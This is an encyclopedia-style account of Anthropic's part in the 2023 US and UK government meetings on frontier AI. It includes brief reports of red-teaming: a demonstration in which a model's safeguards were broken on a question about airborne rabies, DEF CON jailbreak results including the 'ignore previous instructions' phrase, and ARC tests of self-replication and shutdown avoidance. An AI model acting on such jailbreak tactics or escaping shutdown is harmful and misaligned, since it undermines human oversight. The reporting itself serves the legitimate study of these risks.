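# Anthropic at the 2023 White House, Senate and Bletchley meetings on frontier AI

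## Anthropic in early 2023 and what "frontier AI" meant

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that builds a family of AI models called Claude. In 2023, when the company was about two years old, governments invited it to the main official meetings on advanced AI, along with the larger and better-known Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the meetings took place at the White House. The US Senate held a series of closed forums in the autumn, and the British government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

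### The company in spring 2023

A group of employees left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had led the OpenAI teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had overseen policy and safety there. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times feature that drew on several weeks inside the company, reported that the group thought OpenAI had become too commercial. A May 2021 Financial Times report, quoted by the researcher Andy Matuschak in *Anthropic AI*, traced the split to differences over direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Dario Amodei said that he and his colleagues expected the technology to matter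 enormously and did not think OpenAI's leaders took seriously the job of building it well.

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. Much of the early money came from rich technologists with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and whose members were among the first to worry that AI might threaten human survival. Roose names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried invested more than $500 million in 2022, before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.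 The backers of 2023 were more conventional. In February the press reported that Google was leading a $300 million round, and in May Anthropic announced another $450 million in a round led by the venture firm Spark Capital, with participants including Google, Salesforce Ventures and Zoom Ventures. By July the company had raised more than $1 billion. It was valued at $4.1 billion, according to the headline of Mammoth Times' *Anthropic — the $4.1 billion OpenAI rival — debuts new A.I. chatbot* (2023).

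These sums are large for a start-up but small compared with the resources of the other companies at the meetings. Anthropic had 160 employees in July 2023. OpenAI had about 375 in January of that year, when Microsoft agreed to invest a further sum in it, reported in the press as $10 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed about 190,000 people at the end of 2022, and Microsoft employed about 221,000 in mid-2022.

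Anthropic's claim to a place among them rested on its model. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it at first. According to *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic's long statement of purpose, the company chose to use Claude for safety research first and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had also been unsure of the model's safety and reluctant to start a race. He put the delay at roughly six months and thought it had real commercial consequences.

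Claude went on sale on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) lists Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo among the companies that had tested it beforehand. Anthropic still chose who could use Claude directly, so most people who used it that spring did so through another company's product. The general public got access with Claude 2, on 11 July. Roose, a columnist who tried Claude in the weeks before that release, found it roughly as good as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with slightly stronger guardrails, though he did not compare them systematically. He also counted Anthropic among the world's leading AI labs.

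### What "frontier" meant

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them. The frontier moves as models improve. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 but well behind it three years later. In March 2023 the term was new enough that Anthropic put quotation marks around "frontier" when it described the kind of systems it wanted to study.

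The term "frontier" was used loosely throughout 2023. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excluded every model then on the market. The British government's definition for the Bletchley summit also included models that match the most advanced ones. Some policy researchers reserved the word for models that might have dangerous abilities. Neither the Forum nor the British government set a numerical threshold, so whether a company counted as a frontier lab depended a good deal on its reputation with the people who drew up guest lists for meetings.

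Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was the nearest thing to a yardstick. It measures scale only roughly, because better methods can get more out of the same computation. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and guessed that the best models of 2023 had taken about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a thousandfold increase over the next five years, which works out to about fourfold growth a year. That is well below the tenfold annual growth that Anthropic reported in the same document for the largest models of the 2010s.

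Two more terms recur in the 2023 meetings. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had more than 173 billion of them. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so governments came to care how well companies guarded them. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful things. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, demonstrated this to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members of Congress interested in AI. To show how loose Claude's safeguards were, he broke them and got the model to play along with a question about making rabies airborne.

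### The argument for building what one fears

Anthropic's reasons for existing start with a forecast that broadly human-level AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving within a decade, though the company granted that the whole picture might be wrong. It extrapolated this from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data and computation, which several of its founders had worked on at OpenAI. Its statement of these reasons opens by comparing AI's possible impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2023), made the same comparison to the Senate that December in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*.

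Anthropic added to this forecast that nobody knew how to make such powerful systems behave reliably. It argued that people checking the work of a system more capable than themselves are like a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The company was worried about future models and wrote that it saw no imminent concern in the systems of the day.

Anthropic's founders turned a research worry into a business plan because, they argued, safety research needed large models. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to deceive people, might appear only in more capable models, so a laboratory that studied small ones could miss them. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. Anthropic's example was Constitutional AI, in which developers give a model a written list of principles and a second model grades how well the first follows them. Demonstrating that large models were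 dangerous would also require a large model. Ordinary customer access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need to do more than send it questions. Roose reports that the founders first considered working with other companies' models but gave up the idea. Building their own meant spending hundreds of millions of dollars on processors, so they needed investors and, eventually, something to sell.

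*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an online post from early 2023 by someone who was considering a job at Anthropic and had talked to staff, describes the company's aim as being one of the "top players", level with OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. A reader asked why it was not enough to work with large models, and suspected an unstated motive. The post's author replied that philanthropy could not cover the cost of the best models, and that Anthropic also wanted influence over AI policy, which is easier to get as a major developer. A company could do research on a powerful model without ever releasing it, but its influence depends on other people regarding it as a leader.

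Anthropic hoped to influence other companies as well as governments. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told Roose that he hoped for a "safety race" in which companies would compete to have the safest model. Clark wrote in early 2023 that his team briefed officials on how AI was scaling, pressed for better ways to measure safety, and accepted nearly every request for a meeting, however junior the person who asked. He said the advice was impartial and included points that did not favour Anthropic. He also said he expected that, as the stakes rose, policymakers would give more weight to laboratories that had "showed up" before it was strategic to do so.

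Very little of this is in the March statement. Anthropic wrote that, if safety turned out to be unachievable, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could act. It also promised to commit publicly to holding back models above a certain capability unless they met safety standards, a promise that became its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. But Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, that it left out how Anthropic would relate to governments and why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Clark said he had left policy out because the document was already long and he could not find an elegant place for it. The case for influence therefore has to be pieced together from remarks by staff and outsiders, and in early 2023 it was much less developed than the case for research.

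### The race objection

The main objection is that another well-funded company at the frontier speeds up the development it warns about. Competitors hurry to keep up, and investors see a new market. Anthropic conceded the danger in general terms, writing that safety-motivated research must not accelerate dangerous technology, and called its own position a balancing act. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models could threaten human existence ought to stop building more advanced ones. By then, a leaked fundraising document had suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the strongest of the day.

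Amodei first repeated the research argument, then gave a reason for selling the resulting models. If the careful company never ships anything, he said, people will use models from less careful companies. He also argued that the abilities that make a model dangerous tend to help make it safer, since a model that understands language well enough to be misused may also understand it well enough to detect when it is breaking its own rules. Finally, he argued that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, the work would fall to people who did not care. Roose found this last argument the least convincing, because it assumes that Anthropic's motives would survive competition. Matuschak had similarly complained in the spring that founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to go faster, and that the company had not explained how it would resist them.

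The effect of Anthropic's entry depended on what other companies would have done anyway. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports that Anthropic staff argued OpenAI already meant to go as fast as it could, so a new competitor gave it no extra reason to hurry and might even take some of its customers and investors. If they were right, Anthropic's entry did little harm. Nobody could test this, though, and the same post acknowledges that a new laboratory might raise excitement about the whole field. Anthropic had held Claude back when it could have released it before ChatGPT, to its own disadvantage, and it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable. But it was also raising money for a much larger model.

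The disagreement continued after 2023. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic now calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own. The State of AI reported that Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

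### The political setting and the four convenings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing AI. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the risks, a departure that Fortune (2026) still refers to. Later that month hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The US Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the European Union was still negotiating its own. Officials needed people who could explain the technology, and Clark said requests to his team had risen hugely since ChatGPT's launch.

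Four gatherings followed in 2023. The July event launched the voluntary commitments, eight non-binding pledges on safety, security and trust. The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door Senate sessions led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

| Date in 2023 | Convening | Who represented Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
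| 21 July | White House launch of the voluntary commitments | Dario Amodei |
| 13 September to 6 December | Senate AI Insight Forums | Jared Kaplan, chief scientist, at the 6 December session on risk |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Dario Amodei |

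## The White House meeting of May 2023 and why Anthropic was invited

On 4 May 2023 the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials at the White House. Three of the companies were predictable choices, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT, Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and Google was rushing to release a rival. But Anthropic had no product that the general public could sign up for. *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023), the Associated Press preview of the event, opened with Google, Microsoft and "two other companies".

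### The meeting

ChatGPT had pushed AI up the president's agenda that spring. In early April, aides showed Joe Biden the chatbot in the Oval Office by asking it to turn a Supreme Court ruling about New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song, Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023). Senior officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI policy, and chief of staff Jeff Zients's office steered the work.

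Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote the invitation and proposed a "frank discussion" of the risks that each side saw in current and near-term AI, according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). She also wrote that Biden expected "companies like yours" to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, according to a Reuters story in TechCentral.

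The White House readout, its official summary of the meeting, lists ten senior officials: Harris; Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Prabhakar; Zients and his deputy, Bruce Reed; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Lael Brainard, who ran economic policy; Susan Rice, who ran domestic policy; Stuart Delery, the White House counsel; and Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to Biden. Dario Amodei attended with Sundar Pichai of Google and Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bose and Shepardson reported for Reuters in *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* that the meeting lasted two hours, while McCabe wrote in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI* that it lasted more than an hour.

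The discussion covered three subjects. Officials wanted companies to be more open with policymakers and the public about their systems, and to protect those systems from attackers. They also wanted better ways to evaluate and verify the systems' safety, security and effectiveness. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to MeriTalk, and asked them to "educate us" about what protections society needed. Harris was firmer, telling them they had a legal responsibility for the safety of their products and that the administration was open to new regulations and laws.

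Both sides agreed that AI needed better safeguards, and the executives promised to keep talking to the administration, but the companies did not commit to any particular test, deadline or reporting duty. The White House kept reporters out, and its readout attributes no remark to any of the executives, so there is no official record of what Amodei contributed.

Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI the following month, described a more definite purpose in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He said that Biden and Harris had brought the chief executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, which the companies then came back with in July. The readout does not mention such commitments, and Buchanan was speaking a year later, when he knew the outcome. But the work did begin soon after the meeting, and by 20 June Diamond's sources expected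 companies to announce commitments within weeks.

### The morning's announcements and the DEF CON exercise

A few hours before the meeting, the White House announced three measures in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the national total to 25. The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules that summer for federal agencies' own use of AI, though the draft did not come out until 1 November. Seven AI developers would let the public test their models in August at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas.

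The research money was modest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an annotated copy of the announcement, *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). In it, Josh Wallin compared the money with federal AI spending of more than $3.2 billion in the 2022 financial year. His colleague Tim Fist put the cost of building one new leading AI system at around $100 million. At that price, the money for all seven institutes would have paid for one system and part of another.

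The DEF CON exercise was the only one of the three measures that called for Anthropic's participation. The other developers in the original announcement were Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta joined before August. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, eight companies built the models under test, and Microsoft took part in another capacity. Three non-profit and volunteer groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran the event, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Mislove (2023), who worked in Prabhakar's office, writes in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office helped design the challenges.

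Over two and a half days 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models on 21 topics. They tried to make a model break its own rules or get something wrong, and they submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The organisers published their findings the following April. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives these success rates:

| What contestants tried to get from the model | Submissions that judges accepted |
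|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or administrator access to a fictitious firm's network | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

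The models were fairly hard to push into offensive statements but easy to push into errors. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, then a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions with false premises worked much better. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar produces little iron. ITPro Today reported that the models mostly resisted requests to role-play as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother, but the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and story-writing among the tactics that worked.

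These percentages do not show how often a model would fail an ordinary user, because contestants submitted about one attempt for every six conversations, presumably their better ones. The models were also not comparable, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied finished systems with extra layers of protection. The organisers left the companies' names off the results, so the results do not show how Claude did.

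Mislove thought the exercise showed that outside red-teaming could find bias and privacy problems as well as security flaws. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had warned beforehand, in O'Brien and Boak's report, that a one-off event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit. CyberScoop concluded that the exercise had exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models then on the market. The convention held a second exercise in 2024, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes as less flashy and closer to a realistic evaluation.

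### What officials said about the guest list

The administration publicly described the four companies as American and "at the forefront of AI innovation". The evening before the meeting, a senior official used nearly the same phrase to reporters and gave no criteria for it, according to the White House transcript *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). No reporter on the call asked why Anthropic was coming.

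Reporters asked why Meta was not invited. An official told CNN that the meeting was for companies currently leading in the field, "especially on the consumer-facing product side". Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited*, found the omission glaring because Meta's chief executive had mentioned AI more than 20 times in his opening remarks to investors the week before.

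Prabhakar, who signed the invitation, and Zients and Reed, whose office ran AI policy, are best placed to explain the guest list. Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) counted all three among the key figures that May. None of them has given a public account that settles how they chose the four companies. In his interview, Buchanan said the White House wanted to deal with companies because private firms had invented modern AI, whereas nuclear weapons and space flight had much stronger roots in government. That reasoning would apply to a dozen firms, so explaining Anthropic's invitation requires asking what it had in May 2023 that the uninvited companies lacked.

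### Model capability

Fist wrote that the four companies had together produced most of the largest state-of-the-art systems of the previous two years. That would be true even if Anthropic had contributed only one of them. There is better evidence on Claude itself, though officials could have seen only some of it.

In November 2022 Stanford researchers published HELM, a benchmark that gave 30 language models the same set of tests. An early Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness. One of the models closest to it in the results, from Microsoft and Nvidia, was ten times its size.

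The most direct comparison appeared six days after the White House meeting. Chatbot Arena, a new project by researchers at Berkeley, let users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It used chess-style ratings, under which a model *d* points ahead of another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. On 10 May GPT-4 had 1,274 points, Claude 1,224, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, 1,155. At those ratings, GPT-4 should have beaten Claude about 57 per cent of the time, and Claude should have beaten GPT-3.5 about 60 per cent of the time. Vicuna, a chatbot that academics had built on Meta's LLaMA model, had 1,083 points and should have lost to Claude in roughly seven contests out of ten. When the Arena added Google's PaLM 2 later that month, it came sixth.

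Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported 67 per cent for GPT-4 and 48 per cent for GPT-3.5. Anthropic later reported 56 per cent for Claude 1.3, its April 2023 model. Meta reported 24 per cent for the largest LLaMA. The companies ran their own tests and their methods differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude and LLaMA.

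Anthropic's training compute is harder to establish because the company did not disclose it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). Meta's LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. The same rule gives about 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, from 2022. The research group Epoch AI later estimated about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^24 for Claude 2. The Claude 2 estimate relies on indirect evidence and concerns a model released in July, so it is only a rough guide to what Anthropic had in May. It would put Anthropic's training compute well below OpenAI's and well above that of the models Meta had published.

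Outside testers also treated Claude as a peer of GPT-4. In March 2023 the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI risk, reported that it had tested whether early versions of both models could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and avoid being shut down. Neither could, though both managed some of the steps. In notes on the announcement, Fist singles out OpenAI for letting an external evaluator examine GPT-4 before release, but Anthropic had given the same evaluator access to Claude.

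### Consumer products

The explanation the official gave CNN fits Anthropic less well than the other invited companies. TechCentral put ChatGPT's audience at more than 100 million people a month. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to everyone on the day of the meeting, and Google had been admitting Americans and Britons to Bard from a waiting list since March. The general public could still use Claude only through other companies' products, such as Poe, an app from the question-and-answer site Quora.

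Some of the companies left out did better on this measure. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, released a public chatbot, HuggingChat, on 25 April. Inflection, a start-up run by a co-founder of DeepMind, launched its chatbot Pi on 2 May, two days before the meeting. Stability AI's image generator was already popular.

The remark makes more sense as an answer to CNN's question. Meta had no generative AI product on the market, and its chief technology officer was promising one by December, so a test based on current products excluded it. The official also said "especially", which left room for a company that led in some other way. The remark adequately explains why Meta was left out, but it cannot also explain why Anthropic was invited.

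### Money and backers

O'Brien and Boak described the two start-ups at the meeting as "Microsoft-backed OpenAI and Google-backed Anthropic". A simple reading of this description is that the White House invited Microsoft, Google and the start-up each had invested in.

Anthropic was rich for a start-up. It had raised well over $600 million before Google invested, while Inflection had announced $225 million and Hugging Face and Stability AI had each announced rounds of about $100 million. At Fist's figure of $100 million for each new system, a company needed funds on Anthropic's scale to stay at the frontier for more than one model.

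But it does not explain the list. Amazon and Meta could have bought every start-up in this comparison, and the White House invited neither. Google's backing is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's invitation. Pichai was there to represent Google, which had a minority stake in Anthropic and did not run it. If the White House had been thinking mainly about ownership, Amodei would have been the easiest guest to leave out.

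### Ties to policymakers

Anthropic was better known in Washington than its size would suggest, largely because of Jack Clark, the co-founder who led its policy work. While still at OpenAI in 2019, Clark testified to the House intelligence committee about faked video and to the House science committee about AI's effects on society. In April 2022 Raimondo, who attended the May 2023 meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, appointed Clark to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. That September he appeared for Anthropic before the Senate commerce committee.

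A seat on that committee also did not guarantee a company a place at the meeting on 4 May. Google and Microsoft had people on the committee, but so did Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, whose chief executives did not attend. OpenAI attended without having anyone on the committee.

Anthropic also had a less visible link to Washington through philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit whose fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico drew attention to Open Philanthropy's connections with Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, had been an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, is married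 to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards remote catastrophes and towards rules that suited the leading laboratories. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda.

This is weak evidence about the May invitation. The placements that Politico described were mostly in Congress and the departments, but the invitation came from the top of the White House. Buchanan's background is a closer link, since he had come to government from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had founded with a $55 million grant. But Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and nobody has produced evidence that it or anyone it funded had a say in the guest list. The funding did help build a community of officials and analysts who already took Anthropic's concerns seriously. A small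 sign of this is that Fist's notes explained the safety problem with the same chess comparison Anthropic had used in March.

### Reputation for safety

Anthropic may have been invited because it talked about safety more than the other companies did. The official on the press call said that many of the companies had "spoken to their responsibilities" and that the White House wanted to discuss how they would fulfil those pledges. Anthropic had published its long statement on safety eight weeks earlier.

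The agenda did not focus on Anthropic's main worries. The official's answer listed risks to safety and security, civil rights, privacy, democracy and jobs, with examples such as self-driving cars, biased housing decisions and deepfakes. It did not mention AI systems that escape human control. The announcement did name AI safety as a national security concern in its own right, alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity, which Fist thought notable, but only in one phrase of a long document.

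Reputation doesn't explain the whole list either. The White House called in Google and Microsoft to press them about their conduct. Hugging Face was not there, although it was known for openness and employed Margaret Mitchell, a prominent AI ethics researcher, as its chief ethics scientist. At most, a reputation for safety may have decided the matter for a company that officials already considered a leader.

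### Who was in and who was out

The later guest lists of 2023 help distinguish between these explanations. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) names the seven companies that made voluntary commitments in July. Eight more joined in September. The British government drew up a much longer list for Bletchley in November. This table includes only the companies from that list that are also relevant to the American comparison.

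| Company | White House, 4 May | Commitments, July | Commitments, added in September | Bletchley, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Google (Alphabet) | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | | Yes |
| Inflection | No | Yes | | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stability AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
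| IBM | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palantir | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scale AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | No | No | No | Yes |

Meta's absence in May counts against any explanation of the invitations based on size, since it had money, computing power and billions of users. But it lacked a model near the level of GPT-4 or Claude. It released a stronger model, Llama 2, on 18 July, three days before it appeared at the White House.

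Amazon is a similar case. It had announced its own Titan models in April but offered them only in a limited preview, on a service that also sold access to Anthropic's Claude. It was probably included in July more for its data centres than for Titan. CNAS (2023) observed that the seven July companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems, and Amazon had at least the supercomputers.

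Anthropic was invited in May and Inflection was not, although only Inflection had a consumer chatbot. This is the clearest evidence that companies were not chosen for their consumer products. But Inflection published no test results until late June, when it reported scores slightly above GPT-3.5's for the model behind Pi. A month later it was among the companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as the three AI laboratories among the signatories, alongside four established technology giants.

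Cohere's absence is hard to explain by capability. It sold language models to businesses, as Anthropic did, and in the spring of 2023 its Command model ranked above Anthropic's older 52-billion-parameter model on Stanford's leaderboard. Nationality may explain it, since the White House described its guests as four American companies and Cohere is Canadian. The same reason would exclude Stability AI, which is British and whose language models were also small. Nationality cannot have been a strict criterion, because both companies joined the commitments in September, but it may have mattered more when there were only four places.

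Hugging Face is American, had a public chatbot and was well regarded by ethics researchers. In 2022 it had helped organise the development of BLOOM, a very large open model. But HuggingChat ran on a model that volunteers had adapted from Meta's LLaMA, and nobody ranked it near Claude.

Capability is therefore the only explanation that fits all six companies, provided that Cohere's nationality counted against it. If the White House had chosen companies for their money and consumer reach, it would have invited Meta and Amazon. Choosing by ties would also have meant inviting Amazon, and choosing by reputation for responsible conduct might have meant inviting Hugging Face. Few of the eight companies that joined in September were trying to build the most capable general-purpose models, which shows that the White House relaxed the standard once it wanted broad support for the commitments.

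The people choosing the invitees still had to learn which laboratories were most capable. The Arena ratings came out too late, Claude's programming score wasn't published until July, and Anthropic did not disclose its training compute. Officials in early May must have relied largely on what informed people told them about which laboratories were ahead. Anthropic's connections probably helped. Clark had spent years explaining AI to officials, and a company without such a person might have built an equally good model and gone unnoticed. This is an inference from the pattern of invitations, and a candid account from Prabhakar, Reed or Zients could show it to be wrong.

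### The researchers who were not in the room

Several AI ethics researchers objected to the whole guest list. Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, complained on Twitter that the president was asking for people's rights to be protected by the same men who had caused the problems and fired people for warning about them. Biden had asked the executives to say what society most needed for its protection, and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford wrote that they could not tell the country this. The author Brandeis Marshall proposed a counter-meeting with Hugging Face, the Algorithmic Justice League and two research institutes. Creative Collaboration's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023) reports all three reactions and connects them to a long-running split between researchers who study present harms such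 as bias and those who worry about future catastrophe. Tech Newsday's *Biden's meeting with AI firms displeases ethics experts* (2023) adds the charge that several of the invited companies had poor records on ethics. Gebru's history was with Google, but Anthropic was open to the wider objection because it was also being asked to advise on risks it helped to create and profited from.

An official had addressed the complaint before it was made, telling reporters on the eve of the meeting that the White House was in constant contact with non-profits and academic experts as well as companies. In its readout, the White House described the meeting as part of a wider effort that included civil rights organisations. On 20 June, Biden followed up in San Francisco by meeting eight experts from universities and advocacy groups, as Fortune (2023) reported. One of them was Joy Buolamwini, the founder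 of the Algorithmic Justice League.

That addressed the complaint about access to the president but did less about influence over policy. Diamond, reporting on the San Francisco meeting, also wrote that leading AI companies were already working with the White House on the wording of their safety commitments.

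## The voluntary commitments of July 2023 and how well Anthropic kept them

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the May meeting, Biden announced at the White House that Anthropic and six other AI companies had made the eight voluntary commitments. A company that broke one faced no penalty. Biden said the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

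### From the May meeting to the July text

Little is public about the negotiation. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House's fact sheet for the July event, mentions a second meeting after the one on 4 May. The companies had asked for this second meeting, which was about cybersecurity. The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments about the pledges, including those of Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, but not China's. Earlier in July, Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups, but the White House described that meeting as a discussion of AI's risks, without mentioning the pledges.

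Published accounts leave out who proposed each pledge and what the companies refused to accept. Anthropic was at least a willing party. It wrote in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published five days after the event, that it had been "pleased to advocate for and join in" the commitments. The final text mentions Claude 2, which Anthropic released on 11 July, so the drafters were probably still editing in the last ten days before the event, unless Anthropic had told them about the model in advance.

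The other July signatories were Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September Raimondo and Zients hosted the second group of eight, which included IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. The announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges a bridge to government action. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

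### The eight pledges

The full July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain terms, the companies promised the following:

1. They will red-team their models, using their own staff and independent experts. For major releases they will give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking, the model's use of tools and control of physical equipment, its ability to copy itself, and bias.
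2. They will work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company will set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards.
3. They will protect the weights of unreleased models. Only staff who need the weights for their work may have access to them, and the company must store them securely and watch for insider threats.
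4. They will encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, by offering bounties or prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing scheme for software bugs.
5. They will develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell whether AI made a piece of audio or visual content, along with tools for checking whether it came from the company's own system.
6. They will publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities and limitations, the uses it does and does not suit, the results of safety tests, and its effects on fairness and bias.
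7. They will give priority to research on AI's risks to society, particularly bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. This pledge also includes general promises to empower trust and safety teams and to protect children.
8. They will develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. They will also support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

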